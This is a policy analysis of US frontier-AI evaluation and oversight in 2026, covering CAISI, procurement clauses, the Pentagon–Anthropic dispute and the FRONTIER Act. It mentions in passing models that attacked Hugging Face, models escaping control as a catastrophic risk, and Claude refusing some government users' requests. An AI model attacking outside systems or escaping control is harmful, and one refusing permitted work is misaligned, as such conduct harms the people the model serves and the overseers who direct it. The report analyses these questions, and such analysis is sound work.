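The developers have also begun to arrange other tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, and in September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for outside auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked in the Associated Press report what role is left for government testing if companies set up or hire their own evaluators. CAISI could check the auditors' work. Scott Kupor, a senior official on Trump's new AI task force, seemed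 to favour something similar. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance. CAISI could hardly do this for the whole industry on its present budget.

### How the public reports stopped

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 10 June 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The newspaper cited several unnamed people.

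The report of the order comes from those unnamed sources, but there is stronger evidence that the centre stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press stated this in November without attributing it to anyone. It added that Congress had started asking about the halt in August, but did not name the members who asked or report any answer.

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a report on how well a model attacks power stations, for instance, might help an attacker choose a model. But CAISI could withhold such scores, along with any prompts that still worked, and publish the model's name, the test dates, the kinds of danger examined and whether the developer had fixed the problems found. AISI disclosed more than that about Claude Mythos Preview. If the Journal's sources described the order correctly, the order went well beyond what security requires.

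Since the halt, outsiders have had no way to tell whether CAISI found a model fairly safe, found it dangerous, or never tested it. This hurts hospitals, state governments and small companies most, because they can't run such tests themselves. It also makes it harder for Congress to judge whether a larger budget would be well spent.

The halt came during a confused change of leadership. In April the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as its director, and he was gone four days later. Axios wrote that he was "reportedly pushed out", while the Associated Press said outright that he was fired. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who now heads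 NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

Nobody has shown that either departure was connected to the order to stop publishing. Still, the turnover would have made the order harder to resist. A director a few weeks into the job has had little time to win allies in Congress or among scientists. An acting director who also runs a large agency has less time to defend the centre's reports, and the administration can replace him at any time.

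### An informal line to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a report published on 8 November, that someone had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not name the office or the person who made the request. It withheld its sources' names to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre.

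The two people no longer work for the government, although the Associated Press described them as having knowledge of ongoing conversations. Their account fits other events that autumn. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. It answers directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such a body could be expected to want CAISI's findings, but the Associated Press did not report that it was the office in question.

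CAISI has never had much legal independence from the White House. The news agency calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. A president could always have asked the secretary for a test result. An informal arrangement still matters because it leaves fewer records. If a White House aide phones a scientist and suggests softening a paragraph about a company, there may be no memo for Congress, an inspector or a court to find later.

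The 2026 funding package barred agencies from using their money to relocate offices or employees without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk. Formally transferring CAISI's staff to the White House would probably have needed that approval, but an informal request may avoid the requirement because Congress would have nothing to vote on.

Critics fear that officials could change or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, though the Associated Press quotes no one who claims that this has happened. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argues more broadly that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which it can decide in secret, and that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Clayton, who directs national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, and its other leaders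 include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. CAISI's plans for 2027 mention weapons and cyberattacks but not risks to consumers, privacy or civil rights, which gives Toh's argument some support.

Others argue that the centre's new closeness to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. The argument about prominence is plausible, because a warning that might go unread in a technical report could stop a launch if it reached the president's staff in time. The Super Intelligence Force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, so a tester's findings could quickly reach someone with legal powers.

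The argument about money is weaker. The administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget, and Kratsios spoke in support of it, months before the Associated Press reported the informal arrangement. Congress decides the budget in any case, and its members have less reason to pay for test results that only the White House can see.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office suggests that closeness to a head of government is not the main danger. The British government announced the move openly, and AISI kept publishing. CAISI is also close to the head of government but does not publish, so outsiders could not tell if a finding changed on its way to the White House.

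### The undisclosed evaluation framework

The administration also has an unpublished framework for evaluating frontier models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes it as a way of deciding which models companies can release. This is Marcus's interpretation, and he is a prominent critic of the AI industry. If he is right, the United States has something close to a licensing system, though Congress has not passed a law creating one.

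Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to obtain it. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, with almost all of the text blacked out. The pages show little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. They do not show what would make a model fail, who runs the tests, whether a company can appeal or what part CAISI plays.

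Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer in the case, argues that secret criteria invite corruption, as well as mistakes that more openness could prevent. She expected the two sides to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more records.

Her concern about corruption is reasonable even if every official involved is honest. A testing body has to keep its questions secret, but it can publish the topics it covers and the pass mark. Without a published pass mark, officials could hold one company to a stricter standard than another, and the company that lost out would have no rule to appeal to. A developer that passed fairly couldn't prove that the test had been demanding. If CAISI's results fed into such decisions, people would suspect it of favouritism, and it could not publish anything to clear its name.

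### H.R. 9363 and the $100 million that is not in it

Obernolte wants to write the centre into law to make it more stable. He told the hearing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to create a new agency, and that CAISI's evaluations were essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", meaning the agencies that oversee medicine, aviation, finance and other fields. Kratsios also supported putting the centre into law.

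Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no step after that vote.

The bill the committee approved would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the work the bill would give the centre and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted a higher figure but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat,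 said she would have voted for the $100 million.

The larger figure came up again in July, when Obernolte said at a hearing that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". The hearing took place the day after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. FedScoop's report on the hearing still gave the bill's figure as $20 million, but some readers may have taken Obernolte's figure for the bill's.

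| Amount a year | Where the figure comes from | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The funding package for 2026 | Enacted, and probably continued by the stopgap law |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, as the committee approved it | Not enacted; would permit spending but provide no money |
| $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 | Congress had not decided |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment and his later estimate | Not in the bill the committee approved |

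The committee's figure is lower than the administration's request. If the bill passed unchanged, members who wanted to save money could point to $20 million as the amount Congress thought appropriate.

Obernolte has put similar provisions into the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much longer draft that he released with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would also override many state AI laws for three years and require audits of the largest developers. Including the CAISI provisions in a large package might help them pass Congress, but it also ties them to a dispute over state laws that has little to do with testing.

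### What a statute could protect

A law would make the centre harder to abolish, since a commerce secretary could no longer close it with an order, but it would do less to secure the centre's funding. PRIA, a website that summarises legislation, points out that Congress would still have to provide the $20 million each year. A committee that disliked a report, or had heard complaints from a developer about one, could provide less. The centre's legal basis would also expire five years after the bill became law. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the legal basis would expire in December 2031, about three months into the last financial year that the bill is meant to fund.

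More money would not have prevented the events of 2026 either. With $100 million a year, CAISI could have tested far more models and kept more of its experts, but the administration could still have told it to publish nothing. A larger budget might make control of the centre more attractive, because its private findings would be more valuable.

A fixed term for the director would address a different weakness. The bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary, acting through the under secretary who heads NIST, to appoint a qualified director within three months of enactment, but it sets no term of office. A fixed term, such as five years, would outlast the president who chose the director and give the director time to build a reputation that would make dismissal embarrassing.

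But a term only sets an end date unless the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. Without such limits, a secretary could still have removed Burns four days into a five-year term. Congress could require a stated cause, though presidents tend to resist such limits and the dispute might end up in court. Even a strong rule would not stop a director from resigning under pressure, and it would not protect the scientists who run the tests. An administration could also avoid the rule by leaving the post to an acting director, so the law would need a deadline for filling every vacancy.

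A duty to publish would have mattered most in 2026. If the law had required CAISI to release a summary of each evaluation within, for example, 60 days, the administration could not have stopped the reports without openly breaking the law. Members of Congress would have known that summer which reports were missing, and journalists could have compared the summaries with the companies' own claims.

A duty to publish test summaries could still fail if officials classified the important parts, published late or edited out the useful findings. To guard against this, the law could require CAISI to mark every redaction, give the full version to the relevant congressional committees and let the scientists who ran the test record any disagreement. An honest summary also depends on an honest test, and no publication rule can stop a White House office from deciding that CAISI should not examine a particular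 company's model.

H.R. 9363 would apparently create a much weaker duty. According to PRIA's summary, the bill would require annual reports to Congress, but it would also require a company's consent before publication and ban the use of information the company shares to regulate it. PRIA does not state which version of the bill it summarises. If the consent rule covers test results, a developer could block the reports that the public most needs. The ban on regulatory use would also make it harder for the centre to equip regulators, as Obernolte hopes it will. CAISI could still give them its methods and general findings, but perhaps not the evidence that one company's model was dangerous.

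These clauses make sense while access is voluntary because they give developers less reason to withdraw. Congress could drop the consent rule and risk losing access, or keep it and accept that companies will veto some publicly funded findings. Congress would not face that choice if developers were legally required to submit their models, because a company could not then withhold its next model in response to an unwelcome report.

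## Conditions attached to government contracts and grants

A developer can leave its agreement with CAISI without breaking a contract. But a government could make outside testing a condition of its purchases, so that a developer that refused would lose income. The US government already attaches many requirements to its purchases, but few of them concern the safety of frontier models. In its best-known dispute with an AI company, the government wanted the company to remove safety limits.

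### From tender to penalty

Suppose an agency wants an AI system to sort veterans' medical records and wants outsiders to red team it first. Officials put the requirement in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Bidders confirm they can comply, and the winner signs a contract with a clause that sets out the duty, the evidence required and the deadline. Grants work much the same way, through a funding notice, an application and the terms of the award.

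The government can also add clauses to existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing catalogues for the whole government, can change many contracts at once through a "mass modification". In March 2026 it planned to add a new AI clause this way, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). A company that has already hired staff to serve federal customers will find it harder to refuse such a change than to refuse a condition in a new tender.

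The cheapest way to check compliance is to accept the company's signed statement. An agency can also ask for documents, run its own tests or require a certificate from an outside assessor.

If a company doesn't meet a condition, the agency can withhold payment, demand a correction or end the contract. In serious cases it can debar the company, which usually excludes it from new federal contracts for up to three years. A company that knowingly misstates its compliance to get paid also risks a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which helps the government learn about false claims by companies it rarely inspects.

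The false statement must have mattered to the decision to pay, so an agency that learns of a breach and keeps paying weakens its own case. The law also punishes false statements more reliably than poor work. If a clause requires only "a red-teaming exercise", a vendor that runs a weak one and reports it truthfully has complied.

### What federal buyers can ask of a model developer

Three memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main rules for civilian agencies. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers the use of AI. Before an agency uses AI for a "high-impact" purpose, such as helping to decide who gets a benefit, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. M-25-22, from the same month, covers purchasing and specifies what agencies should put in their contracts. M-26-04, from December 2025, directs agencies that buy large language models to obtain the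 vendor's usage policy and documents such as a model card, which summarises a model's purpose, limits and test results.

Most of the testing duties therefore fall on the agency, while the developer mainly has to supply documents, many of which it already publishes. M-26-04 also carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in AI, so the documents it requires are meant to help officials judge a model's neutrality more than its resistance to misuse. None of the three memoranda requires a developer to submit a model to CAISI or have it red teamed before public release.

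GSA's draft clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have come closer. It would have let the government test a vendor's system at any time with its own benchmarks, including for safety. The government could have kept the questions secret and suspended use of the system until the vendor fixed any problems. The contractor would have had seven days to report any change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails. It would also have had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days to evaluate a major new model before withdrawing the old one.

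These powers are useful, but they would apply only to the system as configured for government users, not to the public version. The draft also penalized neutrality breaches more heavily than safety failures. If an agency ended a contract over a breach of the "Unbiased AI Principles", the contractor would have to pay the cost of removing the system, but the draft did not require this payment for a failed safety test.

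The clause would bind the contractor, which often isn't the AI's developer. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with every part of the clause, even though it uses the supplier's model under a standard online agreement that it cannot negotiate. The developer would take on that duty only if it chose to change its terms. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, wanted the clause to cover only AI that directly produces contract work or makes decisions, and to exclude incidental and supporting uses.

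GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of its next round of contract changes (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). On 17 June the agency published a new version, which covers only contracts in which a large language model processes government data. PilieroMazza (2026), a law firm, nevertheless considers its duties on those contractors more detailed and enforceable. Contractors would get written notice and a chance to correct a breach before losing a contract for cause, and they could withhold trade secrets from the documents they supply (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The clause was still a proposal on 20 July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

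The military tests models more thoroughly before using them. Court records show that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) and its cloud suppliers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, without Anthropic's supervision. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department has no standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety. It proposes that vendors take part in benchmark tests before winning a contract, and that a technical team inside the department do the red teaming because it knows the classified threats. It also proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. An unsafe model could lose a sale if there were a fixed pass mark, but without one, officials can accept a poor result if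 they want the product badly enough.

### The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The department had accepted the same two limits while it put the company through 18 months of vetting and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

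That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

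Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

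Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

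In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and had not given it a hearing beforehand. Section 3252, one of the two laws, concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was such an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

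On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that a supplier could do so without bad intentions, and that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse some tasks.

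| Government action | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Hegseth's ban on any dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Set aside in California |
| Exclusion under the Supply Chain Security Act | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

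The surviving exclusion covers the department's own systems and contractors' work for it. It applies to contractors through clauses and modifications in particular contracts, and through requests to certify that they don't use Claude. The law bars use "as part of the performance of the contract", so it is unclear whether a defence supplier could keep Claude in its accounting software. The National Law Review predicts that some companies will remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. The exclusion could therefore have some of the same effect as the wider ban that Lin struck down.

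Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

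The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The Washington majority thought the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, since it had tolerated the company's advocacy on AI safety for years. Lin thought the public criticism was decisive, because the punishment came one day after Amodei's statement and went far beyond ending a contract. Her explanation fits the scale of the response better. If the department had only wanted different terms, it could have bought from someone else, and on 4 March one of its negotiators still wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

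### When the customer wants fewer safeguards

The department had serious reasons for wanting control. Elected governments, not companies, are supposed to decide how an army fights, and a commander can't rely on a system that might refuse an order. The appeals court accepted the worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court noted that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. In one such case, described by Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

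Testing could have addressed part of this worry. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and the department examines each new model before use, so the department could have tried the tasks it cared about and counted the refusals. Lin noted that the government's record contained no discussion of why such testing would be insufficient to find hidden biases. Still, no test covers every situation in a war, and testing would not have settled the political question of who should decide whether Claude may be used for surveillance.

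The Washington ruling affects safety work beyond this contract. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the majority treated such training as a possible ground for excluding a supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". According to the National Law Review, the same reasoning could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

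GSA's March draft would have applied a similar demand to civilian purchasing. It would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training might have remained, while a separate filter might not have. Vendors would have had to report any weakening of their guardrails within a week, but also switch off some guardrails at the government's request. GSA dropped the broad licence in June.

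Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. When competitors will accept a term, a customer can favor the company with the fewest limits, and the others may loosen theirs to keep their sales. The same pressure could raise standards if the government asked for stronger testing, but a new administration can change what the government asks for without a vote in Congress.

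### How much a contract can buy

A developer that cares only about money accepts a condition when V + B > C, where V is the yearly profit from the contract, B is the value of related benefits (including penalties avoided), and C is the yearly cost of the condition.

Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In its funding announcements, the company reported annualised revenue of over $5 billion in August 2025, a month after winning the agreement, and $14 billion in February 2026, when Hegseth issued his ultimatum. The agreement was therefore worth at most 2 per cent of revenue at the start and 0.7 per cent by February 2026.

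The calculations below use the February figure and assume that half of Anthropic's revenue from any sale is profit, so V is $50 million. They assume that a year of outside red teaming costs $5 million, and that a condition that delays launches would cost 1 per cent of revenue, or $70 million in profit. They put the revenue threatened by exclusion at $2 billion, based on Anthropic's fear of losing "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue.

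The small company is modelled on Baker Botts' example. It has 200 staff and is assumed to have annual revenue of $40 million, including $10 million from one federal contract, with a profit margin of 20 per cent. As a condition of the contract, it must get an outside assessment costing $1 million.

| Company and condition | V | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: yearly red teaming | $50 million | 0 | $5 million | Accept |
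| Anthropic: delayed launches | $50 million | 0 | $70 million | Refuse |
| Anthropic: delayed launches, with exclusion as the penalty | $50 million | $1 billion | $70 million | Accept |
| Small company: outside assessment | $2 million | 0 | $1 million | Accept |

On these assumptions, an ordinary contract could buy regular testing from a frontier developer but not much that interferes with its launches. It would not cover any condition that cost Anthropic more than about 0.7 per cent of its yearly profit. A threat to the company's other business carries about 20 times as much leverage as the contract. That extra leverage comes from the government's power to punish, which is the part of the dispute the courts have examined most closely.

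The model also fails to predict Anthropic's refusal, since on these figures the company stood to lose about $1.05 billion in profit. It may have valued the two limits at more than that, counting the trust of staff and customers as well as its founders' convictions. Or it may have doubted that a ban would last. If it saw a one in five chance of a lasting ban, the expected loss from exclusion was only $200 million. The $2 billion figure is also a rough reading of a claim Anthropic made in a lawsuit, where it had reason to stress the damage. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

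The small company depends far more on its contract, which brings in a quarter of its revenue, about 35 times the share that the military agreement represented for Anthropic in February 2026. The company would give up half its profit on the contract to keep it. But it didn't train the model and may not be able to give an assessor access to it, however much it pays. Purchasing conditions therefore put the most pressure on companies with the least control over how a frontier model behaves.

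Agencies could partly correct this by acting together. If they all adopted the same testing condition, a developer that refused it would risk losing every federal sale. To cover sales through resellers, the condition would have to bind the developer directly, or at least bar resellers from offering any model whose developer had not accepted it.

### Do companies keep the promises they sign?

Defence cybersecurity is a long-running example of what happens after companies accept a contract condition. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. For years the US Department of Defense mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they met them.

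The department's inspector general visited a sample of contractors and reported in July 2019 that they did not consistently apply the required protections. Some did not use multifactor authentication or strong passwords. The companies could have checked these basic measures themselves quickly, so unclear rules are unlikely to explain the failures.

From late 2020 the department asked contractors to score themselves on a scale from -203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database. Officials could then compare contractors, but they were relying on each company's own assessment. According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant hired by the company told it that the true score was -142. MORSECORP corrected its score in the database in June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It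 paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a False Claims Act case, of which $851,000 went to the whistleblower.

The settlement shows that liability can be used to catch a false statement, but the case took four years and required an insider. Although the inspector general's sample and one bad case can't establish how many contractors were honest, they explain why the department stopped relying on self-assessment for much of its sensitive work.

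Its replacement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, began appearing in contracts in November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The rule scheduled wider use of outside certification from 10 November 2026, almost nine years after the original deadline. The department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need a certificate from an outside assessor, renewed every three years. If 100 assessment firms shared the work equally, each would have to complete about 255 a year, or roughly one every working day.

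The department estimated that the assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 per three-year cycle, or $35,000 a year. A company with a 10 per cent profit margin would need $350,000 of defence sales a year to cover that, before spending anything on security. Some small suppliers will probably leave the market. That may be acceptable when a company can't protect military designs, but it is less so when a company could protect them but can't afford the assessment.

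An AI testing condition would be harder to enforce than this one. An assessor can see whether staff log in with a second device, but no list comparable to the 110 requirements exists for judging whether a model will help someone build a weapon. An AI clause would therefore need to specify who designs the test and how hard the testers must try, and the agency would have to check some of the results itself from the first year.

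### Research that takes no federal money

Biology has relied on funding conditions for much longer than AI has. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has guidelines for research involving genetically engineered organisms. An institution that takes NIH money for any such research must apply the guidelines to all of it, including projects that a company or charity pays for. The institution therefore can't avoid the rules by using private money for a risky experiment.

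More specific duties can still depend on who paid. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid-19 virus. Local biosafety bodies had approved the experiment, but an official at the NIH institute that had funded the laboratory complained of learning about it from the media. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and had no duty to tell the institute, although federal money had helped to develop some of the tools.

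A private company with no federal grants is harder still to regulate through funding conditions. Some laws on dangerous pathogens, such as those on possessing anthrax, apply to everyone, but many rules on how to conduct an experiment apply only as conditions of funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to strengthen the conditions on grants for dangerous research, so that violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also told his science office to prepare a separate strategy for research without federal money, and to propose legislation wherever the government lacked the authority to act.

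The gap is wider in AI, because private investors pay for almost all frontier training. A government could copy the NIH's approach and require any developer that takes a federal contract to have all its frontier models tested, including those it sells only to the public. This would go much further than GSA's draft. But a company could escape the duty by giving up the contract, and courts might object if the condition had little to do with what the government was buying. A compulsory assessment law, like those that some American states and members of Congress have pursued, would apply whether or not a company held a federal contract.

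### Broadband money and state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump used a funding condition to discourage states from regulating AI. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered "onerous" and, as far as federal law allowed, to make states with such laws ineligible for leftover money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme. Congress had provided $42.45 billion for the programme to extend fast internet connections, and the administration, having cut the cost of the planned networks, expected about $21 billion to be left over. The order also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, including a promise from states not to enforce AI laws already passed.

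A state that wanted developers to test their models could thus lose money for rural internet connections. The order's stated connection between the two was that conflicting state laws would hold back AI services that depend on fast networks. This connection is weak, because a rural cable works equally well whether or not an AI developer has to publish a safety report.

Two Supreme Court cases set the legal limits on such conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. It required conditions to be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it barred the government from threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid funding, which made up more than 10 per cent of the average state's budget. The broadband condition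 has another weakness because a president, rather than Congress, imposed it. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a plan that tied broadband money to a pause on state AI laws.

The financial pressure would also vary between states. If half of each state's original broadband allocation were left over, California, where most of the leading developers are based, would stand to lose about $930 million once, or 0.4 per cent of a year's general budget. West Virginia would stand to lose about $600 million, or roughly 11 per cent. As with the small software company, the condition would put the most pressure on a government with little direct influence over frontier developers. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, later in the same month as Trump's order.

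## The FRONTIER Act and state laws: outside assessors paid by developers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a US House bill, would bind frontier developers whether or not they took public money. It would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department. Because the developers would pay, the assessments would cost taxpayers almost nothing. Licensing and supervising the assessors would still require public money, which the bill does not provide.

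### Which developers the bill covers

The lowest tier includes any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The company would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. It would also have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Two higher tiers depend on the combined finances of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

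| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework, an annual audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

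A company reaches a higher tier only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit and no IVO. This gap is strange because the bill also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, and a laboratory with hardly any customers may well use its best model that way. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let smaller companies train equally dangerous models.

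### The annual audit and the IVO's assessment

A large developer would write its own framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The definition only covers incidents to which a model contributes by helping someone build a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

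Each year the developer would hire an auditor to check whether it had followed the framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises and could restrict note-taking. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

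The annual audit would show whether a company had kept its promises, but not whether the promises were good enough. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an IVO would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In its simplest form, the test is B > p × L, where B is the benefit, p the probability of a disaster and L the loss it would cause. A model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, since the expected loss is $100 billion.

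The bill doesn't require this exact calculation, and the under secretary could add stricter rules for assessments. But the bill's test lets commercial gains offset a danger to people who may never benefit from them. Nobody can measure p well, so two competent IVOs could examine the same model and disagree about whether it passes, and a lenient one could easily defend passing it.

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the repairs were adequate. By day 30, the developer would have to send that opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted version of the original report. If an IVO concluded that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have a week to report this.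 The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether a finding could be reproduced.

The IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems, and a refusal could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. Neither AISI nor CAISI has powers like these. However, the bill entitles the IVO only to what is "reasonably necessary" and provides no quick way to settle disputes about what that includes. The IVO could describe in its report the access it was denied or refer the matter to prosecutors, but either step would mean reporting the developer that pays it.

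### Hiring, licensing and dismissing an IVO

The developer would choose its IVO from those that are licensed. The bill requires the developer to "retain" the IVO and names no other source of payment, so the developer would presumably pay it. The bill bans linking the annual auditor's pay to results, but its provisions on IVOs don't repeat that ban, set a minimum term, or require a developer to give a reason for replacing its IVO. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, and could use them to close these gaps.

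To get a licence, a firm would submit its proposed tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The independence requirement is odd, because AI developers would pay the firm once it was licensed. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the firm lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or let its methods become obsolete.

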